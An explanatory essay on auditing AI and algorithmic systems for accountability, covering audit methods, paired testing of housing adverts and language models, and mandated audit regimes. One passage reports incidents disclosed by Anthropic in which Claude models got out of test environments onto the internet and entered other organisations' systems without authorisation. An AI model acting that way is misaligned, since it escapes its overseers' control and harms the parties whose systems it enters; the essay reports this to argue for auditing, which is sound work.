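# Auditing AI Systems for Accountability, and What Explanations and User Control Add

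## What an algorithm audit is and what accountability requires

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an automated system against a stated claim, expectation or standard. Its purpose is to support accountability, which means that someone has to answer for what the system does. The system may rank job applicants, set prices, choose the posts in a social media feed or answer questions as a chatbot. In a typical audit, the auditor sends the system many inputs, records the outputs and looks for a pattern, such as lower scores for applicants with one kind of name. Academics, journalists, regulators, consultancies and developers all conduct audits, but their powers differ greatly.

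### What counts as an audit

To count as an audit, a test must measure a system against a standard. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition from a recent book by the Marquand House Collective, which describes an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that concern an AI system. The standard can come from laws, standards bodies, ethical principles or a company's own promises. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example based on a company's promise. Google had said publicly that it would never hard-code its search results to favour its own services. In 2010, a researcher named Edelman reported that Google Health always came first in his searches on health keywords. After some publicity, Google stopped ranking its own properties first.

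One person's trial and error was enough to catch a fixed rule of that sort. Sandvig and colleagues point out that this method would miss much else, because a personalised system shows different things to different people. Many harms appear only in statistics covering a wide range of users, so the definition requires a systematic test.

Several related practices have similar names. In an impact assessment, an organisation that plans to use a system predicts whom the system could affect and how badly, and states what it will do about those effects, often before there is anything to test. A benchmark evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score, usually so that developers can compare models. An audit can use that score if someone compares it with a claim or standard for which the developer must answer. A certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system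 meets a standard. An audit can provide the evidence for certification, but it can also find that the system fails.

Audits also differ in timing and scope. Before deployment, an auditor can only estimate risks by testing the uses the developer expects; afterwards, the auditor can examine how the system has behaved. An audit may cover the model alone, the product built around it, or how an organisation governs both. Diakopoulos notes that all of these audits miss some effects on society, because those effects emerge over long periods or are hard to measure.

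### Who audits, and with what access

In a first-party audit, the organisation that built or runs the system tests it itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner tests a supplier's system, as when an employer checks a hiring tool before buying it. A third-party audit is done by someone who neither built nor runs the system, such as a newspaper, a university group or a regulator. Writers disagree about how to classify outside firms that the audited company pays, and some call them second parties because of the contract. It seems clearer to count them as third parties and ask separately how independent they are, since a firm can be separate from a company and still depend on it for fees.

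Independence matters because a conflict of interest can compromise the information an audit produces. Diakopoulos thinks an internal audit's value for accountability depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has. When a product team checks its own work, he prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

The auditor's position also affects what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its intermediate activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). Diakopoulos treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and says the right level depends on the question. For example, an auditor with access to the weights can test whether a little further training would remove a chatbot's safety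 guardrails. Other questions require material outside the model, such as the training data. Because many companies build products on another developer's model, an auditor may need access from both the company and the developer.

### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping, but it can now mean almost any virtue in an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) compares the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower definition for the study of European government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

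The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, an audit office or even a single journalist. The actor can be a person or an organisation. For automated systems, the natural actor is the company or agency behind the software, so *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a forum that questions a responsible party about an AI system.

Bovens chose the word "consequences" to cover damaging publicity as well as fines and court orders. He also wanted to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. But he required that some consequence be possible, because otherwise an actor is only providing information. For the same reason, he denied that transparency amounts to accountability. An organisation can publish everything it has without any particular forum examining any of it.

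An audit can supply only some of these steps. It contributes most to the first, since it can establish facts about an actor's conduct even when the actor refuses to disclose them. It cannot supply the actor's reasons. A black-box test may show that a hiring tool scores women lower, but it will not show whether the employer knew or why the employer kept using the tool. The forum has to ask about those, and it can use the audit's findings to ask specific questions. An audit also contributes to a judgement by measuring conduct against a standard, though the forum still has to accept both the standard and the measurement. Diakopoulos observes that the harder the method is to attack, the less room an audited company has to dispute what the results mean for it.

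Auditors usually cannot impose consequences themselves. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the heads of the agencies. Diakopoulos similarly argues that AI audits produce information, which forums must then work to understand and apply.

Kun is somewhat more generous. He takes seven stages of audit work from a study by Ojewale and colleagues and matches them to the steps of accountability, placing communication and advocacy at the step where the forum imposes a sanction. The disagreement is partly about wording, since bad publicity is a consequence in Bovens's sense if it harms the company. But Kun also holds that accountability requires a sanction, and that neither market pressure nor law is now strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.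 It follows from his premises that a published audit completes the process only if somebody with power over the company reacts to it. He adds a last step, changes to the system itself, because he sees better future conduct as the aim of accountability.

### The Sabre case

One of the earliest disputes over a ranking algorithm went through all of Bovens's steps. In 1951, American Airlines began work with IBM on Sabre, a computer reservation system that went into service in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents could book seats on most airlines through Sabre terminals in their offices. Employees at American learned that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best match, and they called the craft of exploiting this habit "screen science".

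The federal appeals court ruling *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985) uses a hypothetical example to explain one way an airline's reservation system could favor its own flights. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, United's appears first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so an alert agent will not be fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and penalties could push a more convenient one onto the next page, which a busy agent might never open. The court thought the advantage looked small but noted that it was apparently worth millions of dollars in extra passenger revenue. At the time, agencies that accounted for 43 percent of US travel agency revenue used American's competing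 system.

Travel agents and rival airlines complained to Congress about the bias. At Congress's request, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, and the Justice Department began to investigate in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, testified to Congress that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. On July 27, 1984, the Board issued a rule that forbade airlines to bias their displays, with an exception for certain foreign carriers.

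Sandvig and colleagues trace a duty of disclosure to the same rule. Each system had to disclose to anyone who asked the criteria it used to order flights and the weight it gave each one. The clause, which still appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), also covered the specifications that programmers had used "in constructing the algorithm".

Rival airlines complained that biased screens persisted even after the disclosure rule took effect in November 1984, according to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. GAO did not review the government's enforcement of the rule, so the report does not establish whether the complaints were right. GAO was still calling for action to "eliminate CRS biases" in the subtitle of its *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992). After US airlines sold their stakes in the systems, the Department of Transportation's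 *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) set the last of the rules to expire on July 31, 2004. The present rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), requires less disclosure. An operator whose flight search tool favours certain airlines must say so at the top of the results, but need not publish the tool's criteria or weights.

### From housing tests to online platforms

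A published formula does not settle how the system behaves in use. One way to find out is what social scientists call the audit study, which economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a paired test, two people who are alike in every relevant respect except one, such as race, approach the same landlord, and researchers record how the landlord treats each. A consistent gap across many pairs is much stronger evidence of discrimination than a gap in one pair, where the landlord may have had other reasons.

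Researchers later ran similar tests by post. They sent employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha, so any systematic difference in replies pointed to the name as the cause. Tests with live testers are not quite as precise, because no two people differ in only one way and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. In both kinds of test, researchers deceive the people they test and take their time without consent. Scholars have generally accepted this because the evidence is important and hard to get otherwise.

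Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 that researchers use the method on online platforms. They thought a return to disclosure on the Sabre model was unlikely to work, because platforms guard their code as a trade secret and publishing it would help spammers. More fundamentally, they argued that nobody can tell what a complex algorithm will do just by reading it. The discussion site Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Investigators made progress by feeding data into the code and observing the output, much as a housing tester does with a landlord. The paper describes five audit designs, which range from code inspection to automated accounts and recruited volunteers.

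Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across a market, and no single landlord mattered to the result. Online, one company may hold nearly the whole market. Google's share of search reached 98 percent in some countries, so an audit of search is in effect an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues expected audits of this kind to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised corporate opposition. Such audits also fit Bovens's scheme better than the housing studies did, because they identify an actor who can be asked to explain.

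The paired test carried over to algorithms almost unchanged. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Diakopoulos, 2016) proposed a law that would let the public submit test data to government algorithms and receive the results. An outsider could then enter two records that differed only in race and compare the outcomes. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to housing again, using automated accounts instead of human testers.

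### Explanations, controls and the points in dispute

Explanations, explainable interfaces and control settings are also candidates for providing accountability. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular result. An explainable interface is a screen that shows users or overseers such an account, sometimes with a means of changing the result. A control setting is a button, switch or slider that is supposed to let a user change what a system does. None of these is accountability as Bovens defines it. The reasons for one output are not a company's justification for using the system, and Bovens classed participation separately from accountability because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A control comes closer to accountability when it comes with a right to object that obliges someone to reply.

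Views differ on whether accountability should rely on outside audits that need no permission, professional audits under law or agreement, explanations for those who oversee a system, or user control with a way to object. Supporters of these four approaches disagree about whether audits can keep up with the number and pace of systems, how much access an auditor needs, whether explanations reveal harm or hide it, whether user controls work as labelled, and whether audit findings lead to change.

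## The case for auditing from outside without permission

Supporters of outside audits argue that a test is a strong check on a company only if the company cannot refuse it. When an auditor needs consent, the company can choose the question, limit the method or hold back the results. An auditor who works only with what any user could see does not have to negotiate any of this. Housing testers worked this way, and Sandvig and colleagues used them as a model.

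Their list of audit designs leaves out asking the company, because they reasoned that a company that breaks the law is unlikely to say so. They did think a company might welcome an audit that made it look good, and they suggested Netflix as a possible case. In 2014 a journalist at The Atlantic repeatedly queried Netflix's website and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film, among them "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". Netflix agreed to the project, or at least did not object, perhaps because it was proud of its recommendation system. If companies consent mainly when they expect praise, permitted audits will make the industry look better than it is.

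US courts have accepted a similar argument for housing. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper that ran undercover tests of estate agents, reports that since the 1970s courts have recognised testing as a way to uncover unequal treatment. The courts have said that testing can produce evidence that is otherwise unavailable while placing only a limited burden on the agents, and they have allowed testers to sue over what they found.

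Sandvig and colleagues think online tests are even less of a burden, since a large platform would hardly notice the extra traffic. But researchers who run them may face legal risks that housing testers did not. Sandvig and colleagues therefore call for "regulation toward auditability", meaning rules that make platforms easier to test. They also want a publicly minded "algorithm observatory" with the money and staff to audit platforms routinely.

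### The five designs

In a code audit, researchers obtain and examine the algorithm itself, which can reveal design decisions that are hard to infer from outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a survey of audit methods by a British research body, describes a code audit of forensic DNA software. Computer scientists found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match.

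Discrimination is harder to find by reading code. As the Reddit dispute showed, it is hard to tell how a system behaves from its code alone, and the harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data. Code audits are also hard to do without permission, since outsiders usually need the company or a court to provide the code. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits. Of the 21 that looked for discrimination, only two examined code.

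A noninvasive user audit collects information about people's ordinary use of a platform, for example by surveying them or asking them to share their searches and results. The method captures real experience and puts no false data into the system, but it makes causes hard to establish. If poorer users get worse search results, the reason could be their income, their location or what they searched for. Researchers also need a sample with enough people from each group they want to compare, which is expensive. Self-reports add error too. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which people's wish to give the expected answer produced error rates as high as 50 percent. A browser plug-in that records what people see avoids relying on their memory, but many people will still not want to share their health or financial records.

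In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many queries and stores the answers. Bandy describes one such audit by Sweeney, who ran 2,184 searches for personal names and found that adverts suggesting an arrest tended to appear with names associated with Black people. Scraping works well for studying what a system returns for a given query, but less well for personalised services, because a script that sends queries does not behave like a user.

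Sandvig and colleagues add that a scraping audit does not use random assignment, so it cannot easily show causes. Another study in Bandy's review found that workers perceived to be Black tended to rank lower in searches on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites where people hire freelancers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that location can distort such comparisons. A site might reasonably favour workers who live near the customer, but in a segregated city distance is correlated with race, so an auditor who cannot collect locations cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of race.

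A sock puppet audit is closer to an experiment. The researcher writes programs that impersonate users and gives them chosen traits, so two accounts can differ in only one trait. The accounts can also take on traits that real people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as poverty or HIV status. But the researcher is feeding false data to the platform, and enough of it could change the behaviour under study. Bandy uses the term "carrier puppet" for a fake account whose activity affects what real users see. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers this risk almost negligible on a large platform, where a few hundred accounts are a tiny fraction of the millions in use.

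A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people. Researchers might pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run assigned searches and send back the results. Sandvig and colleagues judged this the most promising of the five designs, partly for legal reasons. They found it absurd that the law seemed to allow hiring a person to act like a computer program but not using a program to act like a person.

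Volunteers can also audit a system without the company's approval. Priceline, a travel site, let customers name their own price for a hotel room, and some of them pooled their bids and outcomes on a separate website, BiddingForTravel. They came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was false, but their methods were informal, so this remained an allegation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's list keeps these five designs and adds a sixth, the API audit. An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. Sandvig and colleagues had treated API queries as a form of scraping, but the Institute has good reason to separate them. The platform builds the API and decides what it returns, and the results may differ from what users see on the website. An outsider who relies on an API therefore depends on the company again. This matters less when the API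 is itself the product, as with the face-analysis services in the Gender Shades audit. The Institute was writing for regulators, who may be able to order a platform to build an API for them.

### A paired test worked through

A sock puppet audit is strong because it compares matched accounts. Suppose an auditor builds 200 pairs of profiles. The two profiles in each pair have the same age, location and browsing habits, but the first shows signs of belonging to one racial group and the second to another. The auditor then records whether each profile sees a certain housing advert.

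In 158 of the 200 pairs, the advert appears for both profiles or for neither. In 30 pairs it appears only for the first profile, and in 12 only for the second. The gap between the groups is (30 − 12) / 200, or 9 percentage points.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 42 pairs that disagree. If race made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect a split of about 21 to 21. The test statistic squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

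(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 18² / 42 = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 6.63 only about once in a hundred audits, so the result is significant at the 1 percent level.

Matching makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation from things like location and browsing habits, which account for much of the variation in who sees an advert. Suppose that both profiles saw the advert in 60 of the 158 pairs that agreed. The advert then reached 90 of the 200 first profiles and 72 of the 200 second profiles. If the auditor compared these as two unrelated groups, the same gap of 9 points would not be significant even at the 5 percent level.

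The statistic does not measure how large the gap is. If the same 42 disagreements had occurred among 2,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 7.7, but the gap would be less than one percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If a single advertiser's campaign ran for one afternoon and reached many profiles, the auditor would have much less evidence than 200 independent pairs would provide.

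Nobody can stop an outside auditor from publishing only the most striking result, which may be due to chance. Someone who tests 100 kinds of advert should expect about one result to be significant at the 1 percent level by luck alone. Auditors can guard against this by stating in advance what they will test and releasing all their data.

### Sock puppets on housing sites

Asplund and colleagues, including Karahalios and Sandvig, used matched profiles to look for discrimination in online housing. They could not tell an advertising system that a profile belonged to a Black woman, so, as the Ada Lovelace Institute explains, they found out which websites members of each demographic group visited most and built browser profiles from visits to those sites.

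They then checked that advertising systems were treating the profiles as intended. They chose a category of advert that was typical of the group but unrelated to the features they had used in training. They concluded that the training had worked if a profile received significantly different adverts in that category from profiles that differed from it only in the trait in question.

The group ran two audits with these profiles. In the first, they collected adverts on several websites and tested whether the number and content of housing adverts depended on a profile's race or gender. In the second, they visited major housing and real-estate sites and compared the order in which each site recommended properties. Karahalios (2020) released the data under the paper's title. The records run from December 7, 2018 to March 19, 2019. They show when and where each advert appeared and which training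 the profile had received. They also list the location, price and number of rooms of the top properties on each visit to a housing site.

According to Bandy, the first audit found that profiles emulating white users saw more housing adverts, while profiles emulating Black users saw more adverts for rent-to-own programmes, which he calls predatory. Tenants in these programmes typically pay extra for the chance to buy the home later and can lose that money if the purchase falls through. The second audit found gender bias in the order of recommended properties.

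Asplund and colleagues looked for what they call indirect discrimination, a correlation between what people see and their protected traits, even if the system doesn't know those traits or use them explicitly. An advertiser's settings, the auction for advertising space and the website's software could each have contributed to what they found, and an outsider sees only the combined result. The findings therefore justify questioning all the companies involved, but they don't establish which of them is responsible or show that anyone chose to target people by race. They also apply most directly to people who browse like the profiles in the study, which not every Black user does.

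### Testing language models for steering

With a chatbot, the auditor can put the trait in the request instead of building a browsing history. An auditor might ask where to look for a home in Chicago and then ask again, changing only what the request reveals about the person. But a language model can give different answers to identical requests, so the auditor has to repeat each version many times to separate the effect of the trait from random variation.

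*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applied paired testing to the housing recommendations of seven language models, some open-weight, which anyone can download, and others closed. The audit looked for steering, the practice of directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race or another protected trait. The US Fair Housing Act covers steering even when it is an unsolicited suggestion. Steering by language models has become a more pressing concern now that people can search listings from Zillow, a large property site, inside ChatGPT.

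Liu and colleagues audited GPT-4 and found that it often steered holders of Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, to areas with fewer opportunities. Samad and colleagues built on that audit by also examining whether steering depends on what a model has learned about a city's history and housing market. If it does, a model could reproduce old patterns of segregation by associating certain places with certain groups, and finding no steering in one city would be weak evidence that the model doesn't steer people in another.

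Many audits that use paired requests signal race through a name. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), another study of housing recommendations by AI, cites research showing that racially distinctive names also signal social class, so a model that responds to such a name may be responding to either. The auditor can reduce this ambiguity by stating the same income in both versions of the request.

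The comparison across seven models also shows an advantage of working without permission, because a company can authorise tests of its own model but not of its competitors' models.

### Are simulated users realistic?

A company can respond to a sock puppet audit by saying that its real users do not behave like the researcher's programs. Auditors concede part of this. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, used accounts that each showed interest in a single topic, whereas real teenagers have several overlapping interests. The accounts were also new, and platforms adjust their recommendations as they learn more about a user. Because the work was costly and needed constant supervision, the main data collection covered only four topics in one location over ten days.

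Small technical choices can also affect an audit's results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock puppet studies after three years and found that the platform's behaviour had changed and that the results depended strongly on the test setup. For example, following an account seemed to have no effect in TikTok's web version, even for accounts that were not bots. An auditor who tested only that version might wrongly conclude that following never matters.

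Using artificial accounts weakens some claims more than others. They cannot show how much harmful material the average teenager sees, but they can give better evidence on whether a particular trait changes what the platform shows, because paired accounts that differ in that trait are artificial in the same way. The size of the effect may still differ for real people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of visibility on Twitter, counts artificiality as a benefit because it lets researchers observe the algorithm's starting behaviour before a user's own activity influences it.

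Researchers are also trying to make the puppets more lifelike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) replaces fixed scripts with a language model that acts out a persona drawn from survey data. Language models imitate people imperfectly, but the study compares each persona only with itself under different conditions, so the model's biases should cancel out if they are the same in each condition. If the model plays a persona less convincingly in one condition, some of the error will remain.

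A more direct answer is data donation, in which real users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. They may install a browser extension that saves it automatically, or request their data from the company and pass it on. In the Citizen Browser project, investigators recruited a varied panel through a sourcing firm and used software to collect each person's Facebook feed. A company cannot dismiss such users as fake, and the Ada Lovelace Institute considers audits with real users stronger evidence of what people experience.

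Data donation gives up much of the control that makes sock puppets useful. If two donors see different posts, the cause may be their friends or their past clicks. Volunteers may also differ from other people, which is why Citizen Browser used a recruitment firm. When the Institute surveyed the field in 2021, researchers had demonstrated automatic collection only on desktop computers, so they could miss what people saw on their phones. Crowdsourcing restores some control because researchers can give every participant the same instructions, but people who follow a script do not behave quite as they normally would.

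Since the methods fail in different ways, an auditor can use one to check another. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on automating such audits, describes a study of YouTube in Ethiopia by Nigatu and colleagues. They combined interviews with sock puppets to examine how the site can recommend sexual videos to people who search for something harmless, such as TV shows. Interviews can establish that real people get these recommendations, and sock puppets can show whether harmless searches are enough to produce them.

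The company could often check whether an audit's results are realistic, since it has records of what its real users saw. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators encourage platforms to let auditors simulate profiles with the traits that the platform's algorithm infers. Auditors would then no longer have to guess whether the algorithm had inferred the traits they intended. But they would again be relying on the company, which could treat their profiles differently from other profiles if it knew which ones were theirs. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide that their accounts are fake to keep the results realistic.

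## The case for professional audits required by law or agreement

Outside auditors choose their own targets and can stop when their funding runs out, which supporters of professional audits consider too uncertain a basis for accountability. In finance, the law requires listed companies to hire an auditor every year, so shareholders do not have to rely on journalists to examine the accounts. The auditor sees the books, follows published standards and faces limits on what else it may sell to the client. Supporters want a similar duty for AI companies, with set criteria, accredited auditors and rules on conflicts of interest.

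### The financial model

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair and free of serious error. The auditor tests samples rather than every transaction and aims for "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. The obvious weakness is that the company pays the auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by a US campaign group, argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had signed off on Enron's books.

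Enron also shows that an auditor's reputation is little safeguard by itself. Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms, yet it approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it more for other services than for auditing. The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register audit firms, write standards, inspect the firms' work and discipline them. The Act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. Anyone who wants to model AI auditing on financial auditing has to decide how many of these later rules to include.

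### What volunteers cannot cover

One argument for required audits is that they would cover more systems. Outside audits take a great deal of labour, as the study of TikTok advertising showed, so volunteers can check only a few systems. Newspapers and university groups also tend to pick systems that interest their readers or funders. A legal duty would include systems that attract little interest, and an auditor who had to return every year would catch some of the changes that a single study misses.

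Professional audits can also cover things that outsiders have no access to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation. That includes the models a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, none of which an outsider can test with fake accounts.

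*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. All of these incidents happened during the companies' own testing, so outsiders could not have found them by auditing the public products, and the public depended on the companies to report them.

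Outsiders hired to look for such problems may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff, and they bring a wider range of expertise, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group. The survey also warns that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what an assessor wants to measure, and that experts do not agree on which risks matter most. AI auditors have no rule for what counts as a safe model comparable to the rules financial auditors use to determine what counts as revenue.

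*Frontier AI Auditing* deals with this partly by grading audits. Its "AI Assurance Levels" are meant to standardise what auditors can and cannot conclude from an audit of a given depth, so that readers do not mistake a light check for a thorough one. It recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also lists what the scheme would need, most of which is not yet in place, including many more auditors, credible oversight of them, clear rules on liability and research into making systems easier to audit.

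### An oversight board for auditors

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho made an early and detailed proposal for a system of professional AI audits in their 2022 paper *Outsider Oversight*. They compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, which differed widely in who chose the auditor, who paid and who saw the results. They concluded that the effect of an audit depends on these details, so a general call for "audits" settles little.

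For AI, Raji and colleagues proposed a national incident reporting system so that auditors could start where harm was occurring. They also proposed an audit oversight board like the one Congress created after Enron. The board would accredit auditors, hold them to standards and help them get access to systems that companies would otherwise keep closed. Raji and colleagues saw the board as a way to give independent critics a secure position, and did not want hired firms to replace them. They also doubted that audits alone would produce accountability.

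Good experimental evidence shows that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

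For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed the terms by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central pool and sending other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect. Pollution also has a true value that a second technician can measure, while many questions about AI systems have no such value, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch. That is arguably a reason to be stricter about who chooses and pays the auditor.

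### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has a working system of compulsory audits. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year "at their own expense". Each company selects its auditor and signs the contract.

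The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act's third chapter and any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Some of these duties are specific, such as keeping a public archive of the adverts a platform shows, but others are very broad, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of children. The platform writes the risk assessment, and the auditor has few agreed measures for judging whether it is good enough. Under the European Commission's supplementary rules, the auditor must nevertheless provide reasonable assurance, the level of confidence a financial auditor aims for.

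Article 37 requires auditors to be independent. An auditing firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm needs technical competence and proven expertise in risk management. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions and not unduly influence the audit.

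The audit report ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt its own report, stating how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead.

Article 42 requires the platform to send both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators receive the complete text and the reasons for each removal. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

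In Bovens's terms, this is a fairly complete arrangement, since the platform must explain itself to a body that can question and punish it. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. An audit firm that wants to keep a large client for ten years has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not formally depend on its opinion.

### State laws in the United States

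Three US states passed measures on auditors of frontier AI in 2026. The Transparency Coalition, whose article describes them, has an interest in their success because its staff advised on the Illinois bill's wording and testified for the California measures.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year. Because the duty falls on the developer, it would ordinarily choose and pay the auditor, as under the European rules. The audit supports the law's other requirements. A developer must publish, and update every year, a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself. It must also issue a transparency report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for the retention and publication of the results.

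California has started by setting rules for auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the term several states use for bodies that check a developer's safety measures. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission to study a licensing system for independent verification organisations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

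All three states need criteria for the auditors to apply. The Coalition says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, and that state lawmakers are using it as a baseline. The framework is voluntary. It describes how an organisation should manage risk but sets no level of risk at which a model fails, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed a sensible process without finding out whether the model is safe.

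A ban on unregistered audits would protect customers from incompetent firms, but if it defined audits broadly, it could also apply to the outside auditors discussed in the previous section, such as a newspaper or university group that tests a chatbot without asking permission. Raji and colleagues, by contrast, wanted accreditation to give such auditors access.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under a rule like that, the developer would benefit more from a lenient auditor than a strict one. The Center also mentions New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, which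 seems to have been too narrow to change much.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

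Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
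- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's structure closely follows corporate finance, where a company has internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But in finance, a public regulator also inspects the auditor, and investors receive the auditor's opinion along with the accounts. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. This may help directors who want to know the truth, but in Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the actor. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members. That board might become an external forum.

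The accord set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim for the board committee to hold a first compliance review. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

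Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The company will also write those standards itself, so an audit can reveal that it fails to follow them but cannot easily reveal that they require too little.

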